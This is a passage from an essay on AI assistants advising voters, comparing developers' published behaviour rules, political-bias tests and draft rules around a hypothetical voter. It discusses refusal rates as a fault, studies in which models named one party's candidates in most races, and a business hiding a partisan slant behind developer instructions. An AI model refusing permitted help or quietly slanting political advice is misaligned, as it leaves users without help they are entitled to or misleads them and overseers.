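A match could follow Ruth's values perfectly and still help her vote badly. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote owe it to everyone else to base their vote on justified beliefs about what serves the common good. He thinks people who can't do this should abstain. David Estlund also thinks a vote is more than a statement of what the voter wants. In his view, democracies have authority partly because they tend to make good decisions, which requires voters to ask what would be just. He doesn't conclude that experts should rule. His *Democracy Counts* examines the appeal of rule by the many, who by definition have no special expertise in ruling, and he argues elsewhere that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone authority over others.

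If Brennan and Estlund are right, Ruth can fail in her duty by thinking only of her bakery. But as with the similar duty Rawls describes, it is up to her whether to fulfil it, so the assistant may not change her priorities without her knowledge. It can match her by her own interests or by her idea of what is good for the country, whichever she chooses.

Good advice could also make Brennan's standard easier to meet. Lane notes that voting seems to take little effort if we count only the trip to the polling station and leave out the study needed to vote well. An assistant could shorten that study considerably. But Ruth's belief that Party A fits her would be justified only if she trusted the match on good grounds, such as published test results or a few claims she had checked herself, and not just because she liked the assistant's manner.

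### Conditions for respectful advice

These arguments suggest conditions for advice that respects a voter's autonomy. The assistant should advise Ruth only if she has asked, because unrequested advice during some other task interferes with a decision that is hers to make. It should give its reasons, so that she can understand the choice and explain it to her neighbour. It should also show which of her views it relied on, so that she can check whether she really holds them.

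She should also be able to contest the advice, for instance by changing a weight or disputing a claim and seeing whether the result changes. This makes it easier to defer only in part. Woodard notes that someone can give an adviser's view some weight without adopting it outright, or hold it as a placeholder until she has time to investigate. Finally, the adviser should not hide any interests, because Ruth can't discount the advice for a motive she doesn't know about.

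| Response | Asked for? | Gives reasons? | Shows her premises? | Can she contest it? | Hides no interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | No, she asked for help | Only if it explains the refusal | It uses none | Hardly | Not if the real reason is bad publicity |
| Balanced presentation | Partly | Yes | It needs none | Yes, if it gives sources | Only if the selection is fair |
| Matching | Yes, if she wants a party that fits her views | Yes, if it shows its working | Yes, if it lists them | Yes, if she can change them | Only if the developer tests and discloses |
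| Endorsement | Only if she wants the assistant's own view | It can | No, the priorities are the assistant's | Only the reasons it states | Hardest to establish |

Matching can meet all five conditions, but not if the reply only names a party. It also has to show which of Ruth's priorities decided the result and which of Party A's promises the assistant couldn't confirm. Atkinson and Saproza note that real users often ask from accounts with earlier conversations, and those conversations can affect the answer. If the assistant remembers that Ruth once complained about a tax bill and uses this in the match, it should list the complaint among her premises and let her remove it.

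Even an honest, well-argued endorsement that Ruth requested can replace her priorities with the assistant's. This does not disrespect her if she asked for a second opinion and treats it as one, but the experiments by Landes and colleagues give reason to doubt that most people would treat it that way. A balanced presentation is less likely to displace her priorities, though it does not give her the party name she asked for. Declining leaves her free to decide but does not improve her understanding, and it helps her act on her own values only if she finds better help elsewhere.

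Ruth should still be free to skip the reasons. If she is in the queue at the polling station, the assistant can name the candidate and give the main reason in one sentence, with the rest below for her to open if she wants.

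## How developers' rules treat the request

An assistant will give Ruth a one-line answer in the queue only if its developer has trained it to. Several developers now publish a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, and train their models to follow it. Most of the guidance on politics in these documents consists of defaults, behaviours that apply unless a user, or a business building on the model, changes them. Ruth's answer therefore depends on both the default and who may change it.

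### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI published its first specification in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The specification illustrated the second with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to mention the scientific consensus and, if the user still disagreed, drop the subject because everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

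This default would have kept an assistant from talking Ruth into voting for a party. It might also have kept the assistant from insisting that Party B's tax rise exempts firms as small as hers, if she had heard otherwise.

OpenAI dropped the default in February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a version with a chapter called "Seek the truth together". Under that chapter, the model may change Ruth's mind with relevant facts but may not pursue an agenda of its own. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The model should take an objective point of view but present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum if asked. A separate rule forbids helping anyone with targeted manipulation of political views.

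OpenAI gives each of these rules a level of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. The table is based on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), but the examples are invented.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec itself | Nobody during a conversation | The model must not break the law, whatever she asks |
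| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a hidden message | OpenAI | OpenAI adds a notice about polling day in her country |
| Developer | The business whose app she is using | OpenAI | Her bank's chatbot won't discuss elections |
| User | Ruth, or the Spec if she gives no instruction | Ruth or the business, explicitly | The model stays objective until she asks for one side's case |
| Guideline | The Spec | Ruth or the business, even by implication | The reply is short because she mentioned the queue |

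Objectivity is a user-level rule, so Ruth can switch it off, but only by asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts it with tone, which the model may adapt to context. Objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", because the user would have no way of noticing. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own products will never override any rule above the guideline level, including objectivity. If ChatGPT remembers that Ruth has complained about immigration in ten earlier conversations, it may skip the basics of immigration law, but it must not describe Party A more favourably.

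OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. OpenAI retired most of its guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and businesses can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

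He also quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that follows this passage could ask Ruth whether she has thought about Party A's coalition partner, but it could not raise the weight she gives to climate because it expects her to care more about it later.

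### The promise not to recommend candidates

In November 2024, after the American election, OpenAI reported that it had worked to ensure that ChatGPT did not express political preferences or recommend candidates, even when users explicitly asked. Its statement for 2026, last updated on 20 October, contains no such promise. OpenAI now commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. It also bans political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate, but those bans apply to campaigners, not to voters asking for advice.

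The two commitments treat an insistent voter differently. The 2024 promise meant the model should not have named a candidate when Ruth said "Just name one candidate." The current rules treat her demand as an explicit user instruction, which can override objectivity. But the instruction she may give is to take a particular perspective, such as making the best case for Party A or the choice a conservative would make. If she demands a name without supplying a perspective, the model has to choose one, and OpenAI's public explanations don't settle whose it should be.

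Just before the midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. The researchers told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) gives these results in a summary of TechCrunch's report on the study.

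The question contained no political views, so the models weren't matching candidates to the user's views. They didn't follow local opinion either. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, which may explain some of its choices, although Grok also generated the search queries.

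OpenAI reasonably objected that the researchers had used the interface for software developers, and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In September, ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, the voter from West Virginia, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, so the app may still behave much as OpenAI described in 2024. But OpenAI no longer publicly promises that behavior, and could change it without breaking a commitment.

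### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published the current version of its specification, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mostly writes rules for how its model should act, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue and expects the model to work out what a good agent would do.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep political divisions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and not volunteer its opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its view, Claude may politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Businesses can adjust these defaults, for example to have Claude provide one-sided arguments for debating practice. Claude should still avoid false balance and state the facts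 plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic gives Claude's wide reach as one reason for the caution.

An approach based on character may handle unusual cases better, such as a voter who asks on behalf of her confused father. It is also harder to check, because readers of the constitution have to guess what a civil servant would do if asked a third time. With OpenAI's Spec, they can work out that Ruth's explicit request outranks a default, even if the result is unclear in one respect.

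Under Google's published approach, Gemini should by default respond with a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without giving her own. This resembles balanced presentation, and it does not rule out matching once the user has stated her views.

Meta has published more about its goals and results than about its rules. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. Meta thus treats refusals as a fault to reduce, but its announcement didn't distinguish refusing to discuss abortion from refusing to recommend a Senate candidate.

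xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts. The one for Grok 4 in July 2025 covered users who try to force a partisan answer, or a certain format, on a subjective political question. It allowed Grok to ignore those restrictions and look for a non-partisan view. This nearly reverses OpenAI's order of authority, under which Ruth's explicit instruction prevails over the default. It would also have been a good reason for Grok to refuse the Convovo researchers' demand for a single name. However, the prompt governed an earlier model in xAI's own products, and may not have applied to the developer interface that Convovo used.

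### What the companies' tests leave out

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of its Model Spec: training can lag behind a revision, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation that users create.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's main political test. It consists of about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five versions, from a strongly worded liberal one through a neutral one to a strongly worded conservative one. Another model then scored the replies for five faults:

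- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a contested question
- refusing to engage without a good reason

An endorsement would fail on the third fault and a blanket refusal on the fifth, so responses in between would score best. OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral questions but less so on emotional ones, particularly strongly worded liberal ones. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* gives an example of the latter, about "racist border militarization", and reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones.

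The same article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. This is a little harsh, because the five faults serve as a working definition. But they mostly concern the model's manner, and a reply could avoid all five and still get Party B's tax plan wrong. The test also covered only text replies without web search, which voters often need for local races. OpenAI's published examples are questions about policies, and none is a request for the name of a candidate.

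OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. This is only limited reassurance, because most replies have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, it could give a biased answer to nearly every such request and still stay near OpenAI's overall figure. The comparison is loose because OpenAI counted replies and Anthropic counted conversations, but it shows why bias in answers to direct requests should be measured separately.

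Anthropic's test uses paired prompts. One prompt might ask why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other asks the same about the Republican approach. A model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful and detailed. It separately records refusals and whether each reply acknowledges the opposing view. In November 2025 Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The main grader was a Claude model, though the top four scores are too close together to suggest much favouritism.

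By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports finding no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for this result. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of the Claude models, and a judge model from another company rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test can neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's figure.

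Paired prompts also can't directly test "Who should I vote for?", because it names no party to swap, as "Why is Party A better?" does. A tester would have to vary the voter instead, with one profile that wants lower taxes and tighter immigration limits and another that wants higher taxes and looser limits. The assistant should be equally willing to name a party for both, equally accurate, and equally ready to mention the drawbacks. NPR's small test with three invented voters came close to this design.

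For *SpecEval* (2025), a broader study, independent researchers split the developers' published documents into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had a judge model score how well the replies complied. They tested 16 models from six developers. In their main measure, the candidate and the judge came from the same developer, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules as judged by the company's own model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important statements, including the one about political manipulation.

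Each model was tested against its own developer's document, so these averages don't show that Claude behaved better than GPT. A vague rule is easier to satisfy than a precise one, and a model may grade its own answers leniently. The results are also dated, since OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and Anthropic has replaced the constitution that the researchers used. The weakness on political manipulation is the most lasting result, because it shows that a good average can hide a poor score on the rule that matters most to voters. But that rule covers attempts to manipulate people, so it doesn't apply to an honest answer to Ruth's question.

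OpenAI released its own suite of this kind, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI's chart shows compliance improving over time, though the company says part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. A few examples for each statement can show that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they are too few to measure how often it favors one party, such as picking that party in 97% of races.

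So far, the evidence about direct requests comes almost entirely from outsiders such as ITS Rio, NPR and Convovo. These groups often can't test the consumer apps at scale, so companies can reply that the results don't reflect the real product. A company could end this argument by running the same questions on its own app and publishing the totals.

### Who may set the rule

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. The company promises never to use hidden messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to disclose significant changes it makes because of local laws. If a country banned recommendations, as Brazil has, ChatGPT could legitimately follow a different rule there, but OpenAI should tell users.

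These promises protect Ruth only while she uses OpenAI's own products. Businesses that build on the model have more authority over it than she does, and OpenAI encourages but doesn't require them to follow the same principles. Suppose a lobby group builds a "voter helper" on the model and instructs it to stress small-business taxes. Objectivity is only a user-level default, so the group can explicitly override it, and Ruth may never see the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies would forbid mass campaign messages, but a helper that stresses one issue and names no candidate might not violate them. OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that are too restrictive to lose customers. That works for a chatbot that refuses too much, because users notice refusals, but it works badly for a slant that is hidden from them.

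A simple remedy would be to let businesses limit the assistant's political help but not bias it. A bank's chatbot could avoid politics altogether, and a newspaper's could cover only local races. A business that wanted its assistant to favour a party would have to say so on the screen.

Members of the public have had a modest role in shaping these rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked people to rank four possible replies to each of a set of prompts, then had a model rank the same replies by applying the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries took part, and that there was 80% agreement. OpenAI used the results when it revised the Spec that September. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that it clarified "Seek the truth together" and other chapters in response to public input.

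The exercise is better evidence about broad acceptability than about elections. Its 1,000 participants were spread over 50 countries, or about 20 per country, which is far too few to learn what German or Brazilian voters want from an assistant. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement could come from that training and not from the text of the Spec. And a majority isn't obviously entitled to decide how an assistant treats small parties, which need more protection from majorities than large parties do.

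Governments can act as lawmakers, as in Brazil, or as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and are neutral, nonpartisan tools. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

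In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and must give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance relies more on this kind of disclosure than on a required score on a particular test.

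The order doesn't govern what ChatGPT tells Ruth at home, but it may still influence it, because companies would rather train one model than two. Its exception for prompted judgements is also surprisingly wide. If a federal employee asks a model whom it would vote for, she has prompted the judgement, so an endorsement seems to comply. More seriously, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. A government that asks companies for equal treatment should apply that standard to its own text. Developers who want to keep federal contracts may reasonably conclude that one kind of slant puts those contracts at greater risk than the other.

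### Draft rules for the four requests

The philosophical principles can be turned into rules of the same kind. For each principle, the table gives one sentence on each of the four requests Ruth might make. "Anti-paternalism" stands for the objections to withholding information from people for their own good.

A rule that mainly protects the user can be a default that she can turn off. The developer should not let her turn off a rule that protects other people, such as the supporters of rival parties, because she can't give up that protection on their behalf.

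| Request | Principle | Draft rule | Default or fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should I vote for? | Neutrality | Compare every party on the ballot by the same criteria. | Fixed | Swap the parties' names and compare the replies |
| | Perfectionism | Offer the voter a question that tests her reasons. | Default | Check that supporters of every party get equally hard questions |
| | Anti-paternalism | Don't withhold a comparison for fear that she will rely on it. | Default | Count refusals where the assistant has accurate information |
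| | Autonomy | Ask what matters to her before suggesting a party. | Default | Leave out her priorities and see whether the assistant asks |
| Who fits my views? | Neutrality | Match every voter by the same published method. | Fixed | Run thousands of profiles and compare each party's total with the formula's |
| | Perfectionism | Correct false beliefs behind her priorities before matching her. | Default | Plant equally false claims in profiles from every side |
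| | Anti-paternalism | Give the match at the first request, with any warning beside it. | Default | Count how often she has to ask |
| | Autonomy | Show which of her views decided the match and let her change them. | Default | Change one view and check that the result follows |
| Who would you vote for? | Neutrality | Name no party as the assistant's own choice. | Fixed | Press for a name in hundreds of races, in many wordings |
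| | Perfectionism | Name a choice only with full reasons and evidence of good judgement. | Fixed | Compare the assistant's past forecasts with what governments achieved |
| | Anti-paternalism | Give the real reason for any refusal. | Fixed | Compare the stated reason with the developer's own records |
| | Autonomy | Give a choice on request, and state whose priorities it rests on. | Default | Ask readers whose priorities decided it |
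| Is this policy right? | Neutrality | Give each side's case in terms that its supporters would accept. | Default | Ask both sides whether the reply fairly includes their view |
| | Perfectionism | State plainly when a policy would destroy equal citizenship. | Fixed | Ask as users of different politics and check that the verdict holds |
| | Anti-paternalism | Don't leave out a relevant fact because it might persuade her. | Fixed | Check replies against a list of facts that help each side |
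| | Autonomy | Argue for one side only if she asks. | Default | Reveal a user's politics without a request and look for slant |

Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), an earlier statement of the equal-approval standard, is the source of the test for a neutral answer about a policy. Most of the other tests need only a large set of prompts and some time. Comparing forecasts with results is the weakest test because it checks only the factual part of an endorsement.

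Some of these rules conflict, but less often than the philosophical arguments suggest. Respect for autonomy is a reason to ask Ruth about her priorities first, while anti-paternalism is a reason to answer at once. An assistant can do both by giving her a conditional match and asking the one question that would settle it. It can also put a correction about crime figures next to her match, so that she doesn't have to read it first.

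The question "Who would you vote for?" allows no such compromise. Neutrality requires a fixed rule against naming a party, while autonomy would let Ruth hear a second opinion if she wants one. OpenAI chose neutrality in its 2024 promise. Its current rules place objectivity at the user level, where users can override it. That is closer to autonomy, but the rules don't require the assistant to say whose priorities decided the answer. If the rule against naming a party exists because one adviser's preference could affect an election, Ruth's consent isn't enough to lift it, because it also protects everyone who votes differently.

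### "Recommend" or "rank", "volunteer" or "express"

Small differences in a rule's wording can determine what the assistant may show Ruth. In her first calculation, Party A scored −22 and Party B −33. Under a rule against *recommending* a party, the assistant could probably show her both scores in ballot order and let her draw the obvious conclusion. A rule against *ranking* parties would stop it from sorting them by score, and a cautious lawyer might object to the scores themselves. The ban on ranking would also forbid listing candidates in the order of the latest polls, even though such a list recommends nobody. Brazil's resolution bans both recommending and ranking.

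Neither verb distinguishes matching from endorsement. A developer who wants to allow matching but forbid endorsement would do better with a rule such as "Don't present a party as the better choice except by criteria that the user has stated or approved." This rule permits Ruth's sorted list, since she supplied the positions and the weights, but forbids an assistant from choosing the weights for her without telling her.

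The other pair of words, *volunteer* and *express*, concerns the assistant's own view. Anthropic's default is that Claude shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If Ruth asks Claude whom it would vote for, it isn't volunteering an opinion by answering. The constitution lets Claude decline at that point but doesn't clearly require it to, so a tester would struggle to mark either reply as a failure. A rule against expressing a preference between candidates would apply however she phrased the question. In the Convovo test, the researchers asked for a name every time, so GPT and Grok would not have broken a rule against volunteering opinions in any of the nearly 500 races. Under a rule against expressing them, both would have failed whenever they named a candidate.
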